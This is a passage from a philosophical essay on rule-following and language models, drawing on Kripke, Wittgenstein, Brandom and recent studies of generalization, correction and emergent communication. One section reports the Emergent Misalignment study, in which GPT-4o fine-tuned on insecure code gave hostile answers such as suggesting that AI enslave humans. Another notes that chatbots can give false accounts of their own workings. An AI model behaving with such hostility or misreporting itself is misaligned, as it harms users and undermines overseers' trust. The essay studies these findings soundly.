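Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five parts. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each part would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore report the rate expected if passing each part were independent alongside the actual rate. More tellingly, they found that models often contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it. If a pupil stated a rule correctly and then accepted examples that broke it, her teacher would say that she hadn't yet fully grasped it, since her mistakes wouldn't show that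 she had some other rule.

It is also unclear how well people would do. The team checked informally that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, but many people who can solve the puzzles can't write a program.

The study also describes how two earlier groups of researchers disagreed about how to extend a puzzle. In the original puzzle, every grid is three cells by three, and each row has one grey cell whose position determines the colour of the whole row. Both groups wrote programs to generate more examples. One program kept to three-by-three grids. The other allowed wider grids, divided each row into three regions, and coloured the row according to the region containing the odd cell. Both programs fit the original examples. Beger, Yi and Mitchell chose the narrower version because a solver would have had little reason to think of the other. They admit that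 an example they mark as wrong may still fit another rule that explains the demonstrations, so a model can fail by following a rule that the demonstrations allow.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and asked models whose weights anyone can download to apply each puzzle's rule to ten test grids. The best model got an average of 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

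If a model had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on about 1 per cent of the puzzles. If it fully understood some rules and missed the rest entirely, it would get all ten right on 63 per cent. The actual result is well above the first figure and below the second, which suggests that the models applied some rules reliably and many others inconsistently.

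Mondorf and colleagues also found that the networks internally represented puzzles as similar when they required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving something, rather than when they involved the same idea, such as being inside or outside. A human annotator asked to sort the puzzles by idea matched the intended label 97 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the models used different rules. "Recolour whatever is inside the box" involves both an operation and an idea, and two people can follow it equally well even if one would classify it under "recolouring" and the other under "boxes".

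### Examples that taught more than the trainers meant

In an ARC puzzle, the examples are there for the model to continue. Developers also use examples to change how a model behaves, and the model can extend these in ways they did not foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 exchanges in which someone asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw, but is not warned about it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful replies about 20 per cent of the time. It suggested, for example, that AI should enslave human beings. The original GPT-4o gave no such replies.

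The flawed code alone doesn't explain the model's hostility on other subjects. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on exchanges in which the person asking wanted the same code for a class on computer security, and this model did not become hostile. So the two sets of examples taught different things although the code was the same, much as different training can give the same pointing gesture a different use.

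The model's replies fit a rule closer to "behave like someone who wants to harm people" than to "write insecure code", which one might expect a programmer to learn from the first set of examples. Its apparent rule is much easier to understand than adding 4 after 1000. Someone who read several hundred of the exchanges might well conclude that the helper was malicious and predict that he would give bad advice about medicine too. The model seems to have continued the examples in a way that people can also recognize, presumably because it had learned from so much human writing about malicious people.

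Even so, it is doubtful that the model had one new rule, because about four-fifths of its replies to these questions were not hostile. The researchers also trained a model to continue series of numbers, using examples whose continuations included numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. It gave harmful replies mainly when a question had the same format as the training examples. If a person gave malicious answers only to questions laid out like a number exercise, it would be very hard to describe that person as following any rule about harm. The experiments show that the models extended their examples in unexpected ways, and in the number experiment the extension depended on format, a feature most people would have ignored.

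### Testing models with Kripke's challenge

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to the way researchers test models. A model's training contains a finite number of uses of "plus", just as the woman's past did before she met 68 + 57. Researchers usually test a model on examples kept out of its training, or on somewhat harder ones. But these are only a few more cases, and success on them still fits endlessly many rules. Barman, Naim and Asher conclude that this success can't establish that a model has acquired the rule.

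They propose to test abstraction (replacing particular things with variables) and recursion (applying a procedure to its own result), two abilities that they think take a learner beyond finite examples.

The test of abstraction uses pairs of school problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to give the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 of them for different purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each. The formula gives 205 × 17, or $3,485.

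Two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B, did almost equally well when they solved the second problem of each pair directly, getting 91.6 and 90.2 per cent right. When they had to find a formula and apply it, the gap was much wider, with scores of 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. With much larger quantities, these scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems, but with the larger quantities it applied the formula correctly in only 90 of those.

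To test recursion, Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and told them to update a record after every step. At five digits, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, it reached the right sum despite errors in the record. This is the study's clearest evidence of a model reaching the same answers by a different method, and the method matters here because the model was told to follow that procedure.

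At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 39 per cent. The paper treats falls of this kind as a sign that models have not mastered recursion. But a model that made occasional slips, with the same small chance of error at every digit, would also do worse on longer sums. A score of 90 per cent at five digits implies an error rate of about 2 per cent per digit, which would leave 48 per cent of sums correct at 35 digits. The real score is only somewhat lower. A tired clerk might show the same pattern, and we would say that he was adding and making mistakes. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fits this explanation less well. It got 82 per cent right at five digits, so slips at a constant rate would leave about 25 per cent right at 35, but it got none. Something other than slips must have gone wrong with the longer sums, though we can't tell what from the score alone.

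The models named in these results are all freely available, and none is among the strongest current systems, so the scores are weak evidence of how frontier models would do. The argument behind the tests matters more, but it faces a difficulty because the new tests are also finite. A model might write (a − b − c) × d and apply it correctly to every problem in the set, and Kripke's sceptic would still ask what made this the formula it was using, rather than one that changes when a is greater than a million. Writing down a formula can't answer him, since the pupil in §185 could write down "+2". If the argument shows that no score can establish rule-following, it also applies to scores for abstraction and recursion.

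The argument also applies to people. The woman who answers 125 has only a finite past, and so does anyone who has mastered abstraction and recursion. Kripke's challenge therefore can't reveal something that people have and models lack. The tests are still useful because they distinguish a model that only gets the right answer from one that can also state a method and keep to it.

Barman and colleagues argue that Kripke's own solution doesn't help a model in a test, because people hold a speaker to a rule by correcting her as she goes on, while a test contains only a fixed record of past judgments. Nearly all the experiments on sums and puzzles fit this description. When Qwen3-32B got a long sum wrong, the researchers marked it wrong and went on to the next one. A teacher would have shown a pupil where his answer differed from hers and watched what he did next, to tell whether he had slipped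 or had understood a different rule.

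## Conversing with a chatbot: taking part or imitating

A conversation can show what a learner does with a correction, which we can't find out by marking an answer wrong and moving on. Suppose a man looks after his mother, who takes a certain tablet every third day. He asks a chatbot (a language model trained to hold conversations) for a list of dates starting on 1 March. It gives 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 31 March, then starts again with 1, 4 and 7 April. He objects that his mother would be taking tablets on two days running, and explains that "every third day" means three days after the last tablet, whatever the month. The chatbot apologises and changes the April dates to 3, 6, 9 and so on up to the 30th. Later in the conversation, he mentions that he has scheduled her first May tablet for the 1st. The chatbot replies that this is the day after her last tablet in April, and that the next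 one is due on 3 May.

Current chatbots would rarely make the first mistake, but it is easy to understand. The chatbot started doing something different at the end of a month, much as the pupil in §185 did at 1000. Unlike the pupil, it then went on as its teacher wanted, and it later held him to the rule he had explained. The chatbot seems to have been taking part, since it accepted a correction and made one. But it learned to write from people who do these things, so perhaps it only produced what such a person would have written.

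### A child's lessons and a model's

The chatbot and the man came to the conversation by very different routes.

| | A child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first lesson | Follows a pointing hand, copies people, minds a frown | Has a network with random connection strengths |
| First examples | Hears people talking to her about things they can both see | Processes an enormous amount of text written for other readers |
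| What the correction concerns | What she said or did on one occasion | At first the probability of the next word, later a whole reply |
| Who or what corrects | Family, teachers, other children | At first the text itself, later human graders and automatic checkers |
| After the lessons | Goes on learning, and corrects others | Can use a correction within a conversation, usually without any change in its connection strengths |

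Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, emphasizes most that a baby who knows no words may already understand something of how people behave and of the situations she shares with them, and that she needs this understanding to learn what words mean. He distinguishes this broad context from "co-text", which is only the text surrounding a word. Someone who has never heard a shehnai can learn from a book that it resembles an Indian oboe, because she knows what it is like to hear music. Language models are trained on co-text alone. Durt concludes that they do not understand meaning, though he thinks co-text makes up for the missing context remarkably well, because people produced it in the course of their lives.

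To support this, he imagines a person who has only the numerical relations between symbols, and says she would never learn what any of the symbols meant. That seems true of the person, but it is weaker evidence about the model. A child learns to talk without inspecting the signals in her own nerves, and she would understand nothing if she did inspect them.

Children and models are also corrected differently. A father who says "dog" doesn't object when his daughter says "doggy", because he cares whether she has noticed the animal. In the first phase of its training, a model is corrected towards whatever the writer put next, even when the model's prediction was a good alternative or the writer made a typing error.

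The later phases of training are more like a child's lessons, and they make a great difference. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, writes that models trained only to predict text "make lousy conversationalists". In preliminary tests, such models could write an implausible sentence about a cat barking at a dog but struggled to write a truly meaningless one. The ability to separate grammar from meaning seemed to appear after further training on a fairly small set of example exchanges, none of which asked for judgments about grammar. So these models went beyond their examples, like the child who draws four dots after seeing one, two and three. They could do so partly because they had already processed an enormous amount of text, whereas the child relied on her natural reactions.

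### Whether scoring answers is training

Scoring a chatbot's replies closely resembles what Wittgenstein calls training. In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) recommend that trainers tell a machine only whether it carried out a command satisfactorily, because it might take an explanation in an unintended way. The teacher in §208 is in the same position because her pupil has no words yet, so she can only encourage him or hold him back.

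It seems fair to count the scoring as training, even if a score encourages nobody and simply changes the network. The teacher in §143 who moves the child's hand is just as direct, and it would be odd to say that the child had therefore received no training. But people train animals too, and a horse that has learned to jump fences isn't following the rules of the competition, so the fact that the chatbot was trained doesn't settle whether it follows rules.

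A child can also answer back during her lessons, as the girl with the slate did when she showed her elders that their total was wrong. When a grader marks a model's reply as bad, the model normally cannot point out that the grader has miscounted, and the mark takes effect anyway. The trained chatbot can correct a user about the 3rd of May, but it did not learn to do this by correcting its graders.

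Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya think training can shape agreement with machines because people also start out misaligned and come to follow rules alike through common training and life in the same groups. Psychological, social and cultural factors shape this agreement. They therefore propose that a machine observe people who already agree as they carry out commands in many situations, and that its trainers come from varied backgrounds. Alternatively, developers could make different systems for different groups. The April list would be the kind of failure they want to reduce. However, they care only about matching performance and deliberately set aside whether a machine thinks, so their proposals could all succeed without showing that the chatbot takes part.

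Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya also accept Shanker's view that machines follow rules only mechanically, by which they mean without the influence of psychological, social and cultural factors. Suppose a chess player has one minute for each move, knocks over some pieces by accident, and has to put them back. People can debate whether that time should count. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya argue that a machine cannot reassess a rule like this and needs all the relevant guidelines beforehand. This fits a simple chess clock, but it is doubtful for a chatbot, which can give reasons on both sides and may reach a different verdict if asked again. Psychological, social and cultural factors also influence a model through the text people write and the scores they give, and Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya's own proposals depend on something of this kind.

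### A wrong answer without a mistake

According to Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), the April list was wrong but the chatbot did not make a mistake. He takes his account of mistakes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, to assert something is to commit oneself to it, and other people keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. If the man says that a tablet is due on 1 May, his sister can ask why, and he may have to take it back. A model produces sentences without committing itself to them, so when one is wrong, the model hasn't failed to do anything it was bound to do.

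Fenoglio calls this arrangement asymmetric communication and gives three conditions for it. Only the human receiver enforces correctness, only humans are accountable for what happens, and an output has practical standing only if people take it up, so a list that nobody reads has none. He thinks better models would not change these conditions but would make people more likely to forget them. Fitting a pattern, even very well, is therefore different from following a rule.

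A distinction between "use" and "usage" supports the same point. Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, reports that the philosopher Ian Ground cautiously raised it in 2024. The usage of "every third day" is presumably the pattern in which the words occur, which a large collection of text records well. The phrase's use includes what people do with it, such as opening a packet of tablets on the right morning.

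The second condition fits the exchange well. If the mother had fallen ill after taking tablets two days in a row, her doctor would have questioned the son, and perhaps someone would have complained to the company behind the chatbot. Nobody would have held the chatbot itself accountable. But this kind of accountability can't be what makes a mistake someone's own. A four-year-old who counts out six plates for five guests has miscounted, even though her parents deal with the consequences.

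The first condition doesn't fit the May example well, because there the receiver makes the mistake. 1 May was the wrong date before the man checked a calendar, and it would have stayed wrong if he had ignored the chatbot's objection. Fenoglio can say that the man gave the objection its standing by checking and accepting it, but his acceptance only made the objection effective. It didn't make it correct. Fenoglio would presumably answer that human practice sets the standard, rather than this particular man. That view is better, but it means that the man, too, has to meet a standard he doesn't set.

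Fenoglio supports his view with Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as a correct continuation. But Kripke says the same about an isolated person, and the chatbot could pass the test Jones's teacher uses to count him as adding. So the reason for excluding the chatbot has to come from Brandom's part of the theory, which requires a participant to occupy a position in which others can challenge her, impose sanctions and withdraw her entitlements. Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a system occupies such a position, and he leaves open whether future institutions might give one to an artificial system. If they might, the asymmetry depends on how people arrange their institutions and is less deeply rooted in the nature of language than he elsewhere suggests.

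### Mastery as use

Lupyan would regard most of this as irrelevant. He writes "What counts is use!" in reply to linguists who dismiss language models because they can't draw the correct tree diagram for a complicated sentence. His five-year-old can't draw one either, but is a highly competent speaker. Beran attributes a related view to Reto Gubelmann, who argued in 2023 that models still fell short of understanding language but that nothing in principle prevents them from mastering it, since mastery consists in use. In 2024 Abdel-Rahman drew on Wittgenstein to criticise Brandom and the linguist Noam Chomsky for modelling intelligence too closely on human beings. If that criticism is right, it may also apply to Fenoglio, who builds on Brandom.

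In the exchange about the tablets, the chatbot got a rule wrong, took the correction, and applied the rule correctly in a new case that the man got wrong. On this view, it learned what "every third day" means, just as a child who did the same would have.

Lupyan illustrates his position with a short story by Terry Bisson in which bears discover fire and keep it burning all winter. One could insist that it isn't real fire, or reconsider what bears can do. The story makes the first response look silly, because a fire burns the same way no matter who lights it. But some acts depend on who performs them. A bear that presses its paw onto a lease doesn't become a tenant, because the landlord can't hold it to the rent. Fenoglio treats an assertion as something like a lease, while Lupyan treats skilful use of language as something like the fire. The corrected list is like the fire, since it is as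 good as the same list from a pharmacist, but a promise to check the dates every month would be more like the lease.

Even Lupyan's description of use includes a little of what Fenoglio asks for. Lupyan says that language users work out what is on other people's minds, communicate goals so that they can collaborate, and get others to act in their interests. The chatbot seems to have worked out what the man wanted, but it is much less clear that it had any interest in his mother getting her tablets on time.

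Some of the disagreement may come from treating understanding as a single thing. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes positions by whether they credit understanding to plain language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both. He also distinguishes inferential semantics (roughly, a grasp of what follows from what) from referential semantics (what words stand for). The correction about May is good evidence of inferential semantics, since 3 May follows from the rule and the tablet on 30 April. It is weaker evidence that "tablet" in the chatbot's replies refers to the things in the packet. One could consistently accept that the chatbot grasps the inference but doubt that it refers to anything.

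### A friend's bad suggestion

Beran began from a less orderly conversation, in which he asked ChatGPT for songs with a quality he called "melancholic euphoria" and gave a song by the band Stereolab as an example. ChatGPT described the quality in words like "dreamy", but most of the songs it suggested seemed to him to miss the point. A friend's suggestions might be no better, but when a friend suggests something absurd, Beran laughs, argues, and puts on another record, and the absurdity is part of the fun. When ChatGPT makes the same suggestion, he dismisses it and eventually stops trying.

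Beran attributes the difference to trust, which he takes to be part of how people already relate to one another rather than a feeling or a conclusion they reach. Friends assume they are trying to make sense to each other, so they can keep talking while neither quite knows what "melancholic euphoria" means. With a chatbot, trust would first have to be built. ChatGPT can print a request to be clearer, but Beran thinks this would count as *urging* him only if it came from someone he could regard as knowing what such an experience is like. He stresses that he is describing the attitudes people have now and making no claim about what chatbots can or can't do.

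Beran also writes that a friend's silly suggestion is a mistake because of the customs surrounding it, whereas no such customs surround the same words from a chatbot. He cites Pelland, Trächtler and Love, who argue that without shared ground people can't interpret a model's errors as systematic, which leaves the errors "ruleless". The April list is a counterexample, because beginning again on the first of each month is a systematic mistake and the man knew at once how to correct it. (Wittgenstein adds in §143 that there is no sharp line between systematic and random mistakes.) Beran's description fits music better, perhaps because two people who disagree about a date can check a calendar. Nothing comparable settles what counts as melancholic euphoria, so the conversation depends much more on the friends' willingness to continue it.

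His remarks on trust are connected with Wittgenstein's line, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." Wittgenstein adds that he is not of the *opinion* that the other person has a soul. Beran (2024), in *Ailments of the Soul*, takes Wittgenstein to be exploring how human relationships are structured more than how we know about other minds. The aunt who picks up the howling boy already has this attitude towards him.

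In a 2025 article about people who grieve for a chatbot, S. Williams argues, as Beran summarises it, that relating to chatbots as persons is a derivative or "parasitic" case of this attitude. A girl who comforts her doll isn't simply mistaken about it, but her game makes sense only because people comfort each other. The man who thanks the chatbot for catching his error about May may similarly be borrowing a response that belongs first to people. Paul Standish, in a 2026 article that Beran also mentions, warns that talk of "thinking" and "intelligence" in AI may neglect the role of feeling. The son was alarmed at the idea of two tablets on consecutive days. A chatbot can write more urgently about tablets than about bin collections, but it may feel no alarm.

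A derivative attitude need not remain derivative, though. Parents treat a baby's babbling as conversation long before it is, which helps her learn to converse. Their attitude proves right because she does learn, whereas a doll doesn't, even if its owner talks to it for years. Beran allows that if people came to trust chatbots, conversations with them could resemble human ones in important respects. Whether a chatbot is more like the baby or the doll depends on how it responds when people hold it to what it has written.

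### Accepting a correction

A chatbot can easily produce the words of acceptance. *Chatbot apologies* describes an exchange in November 2024 in which a user challenged Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for not providing direct links to sources. The model gave excuses and apologised. When the user complained that the excuses made no sense, it withdrew its claims about copyright and neutrality, cited its training data and instructions as the explanation, and apologised again. *Chatbot apologies* finds this last apology less formulaic than the earlier two. But the new explanation may have been no more accurate than the excuses, since a model can give a false account of its own workings, for example of how it added two numbers.

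The chatbot's later answers are better evidence than its apology. After rewriting April, it should get May right without a reminder, and it should also get the dates right for a medicine that someone takes every fifth day across the end of a year. It should point out that any reminders the man copied from the first list are wrong too. Most importantly, it should object if he changes his mind and says that the first April list was right after all. If it apologises and restores that list, its earlier agreement was very weak evidence, because it would have agreed with the opposite just as readily. In the imagined exchange it did better, telling the man that he was wrong about 1 May when he seemed to expect no objection.

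A person can accept a correction without remembering it later. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming lasting memories could follow the son's explanation, finish the April dates, catch the error about May, and remember none of it by evening. We would say that he accepted the correction and then forgot it. The chatbot may also make the April mistake again in a new conversation tomorrow, unless the system has stored a note of the correction, but that alone would not show that it had failed to accept the correction.

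A test of whether someone resists bad corrections would sometimes exclude people too. A nervous seven-year-old may give up a right answer to a sum because her teacher frowned, and some employees agree with whatever the manager said last. We might doubt that the girl had accepted anything in that lesson, but we wouldn't conclude that she can't add, because she will argue over how many sweets she is owed. Small children also say "sorry" when told to, well before they understand what they are sorry for. These tests are therefore better at showing whether someone accepted a particular correction than at showing whether a creature can follow rules at all.

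People accept corrections to their sums every day without minding that they were wrong, so accepting a correction doesn't require minding, though the man with the brain injury may have minded. An apology is hollow without regret, but no regret is needed to accept that the next tablet is due on the 3rd, so the chatbot could accept the correction even if its apology was only a form of words. Fenoglio would still object that even a system with a reliable record of its own errors hasn't thereby made a commitment that others can hold it to. But in this conversation the man did hold the chatbot to the rule, and it changed its answers in response. To deny that it accepted the correction, Fenoglio would have to require a stronger kind of answerability, which would make it hard to explain what the four-year-old with the plates is doing when she counts again and puts one back.

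### Agents trained only with one another

The chatbot learned "every third day" from human writing, so any agreement it has with the man may be borrowed from that writing. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained small networks without any human language. They were interested in structures that might be relevant to consciousness and do not claim that the networks are conscious, but their experiment also bears on agreement.

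Two agents play a game of ten steps. Each starts with a private number, 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only once. At every step, each agent must choose one action that depends on its own number and another that depends on its partner's. Each can also send one of six signals or stay silent. The pair earns a shared reward when the actions are right, and in the main version each signal carries a small penalty. Nobody tells the agents what any signal means, and the reward doesn't depend on which signal they use for which number.

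After training, the agents chose the right action for their partner's number 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent, the rate expected by chance, when they could not communicate. Each of the ten pairs developed a different code. When the researchers combined agents from different pairs, the signals gave no benefit on average. In 51 of the 90 combinations, the signals made performance worse than no communication, because the receiver acted on the wrong number. For example, if one pair uses the fourth signal for 0 and another uses it for 2, a receiver from the second pair would choose the action for 2 when a sender from the first pair signalled 0.

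The agents could also detect some errors in transmission. Each received a copy of its own last signal, which the researchers sometimes garbled. An agent was more likely to signal again when the copy differed from what it had been about to send, and its next signal helped the partner. Agents whose copies came from unrelated games learned to ignore them, so this wasn't a reaction to just any odd input. The response also varied with how useful a repair would be. A mismatch at the first step after the start raised the chance of signalling again by 36 percentage points, but a mismatch two steps later, when the partner usually knew the number already, raised it by less than 3.

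So each pair has its own agreement, and the researchers could still learn its code, as the visitor learned how the wood-sellers use "a lot of wood". The signals and actions have the regular connection that was missing in §207. Fenoglio holds that conventions among artificial systems are only stable patterns, which become norms when people take them up. He is right that people decided what counted as success in this game, but they didn't decide what the signals meant. If the researchers left the game running unattended, a signal from outside the pair would mislead the receiver just as much.

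It is less clear that a misled receiver has broken a rule. Wittgenstein would credit his two chimpanzees with rules only if there was something like instruction between them. These agents had failures and rewards during training, but the rewards came from the game and neither agent taught the other. Unlike a thermometer, they repair their own garbled signals, but they have no established way to correct a partner. If one agent began using its signal for 0 to mean 2, the other would choose wrong actions and both would lose reward. The partner would have no established way to object, because their signals are almost entirely about the sender's own number.
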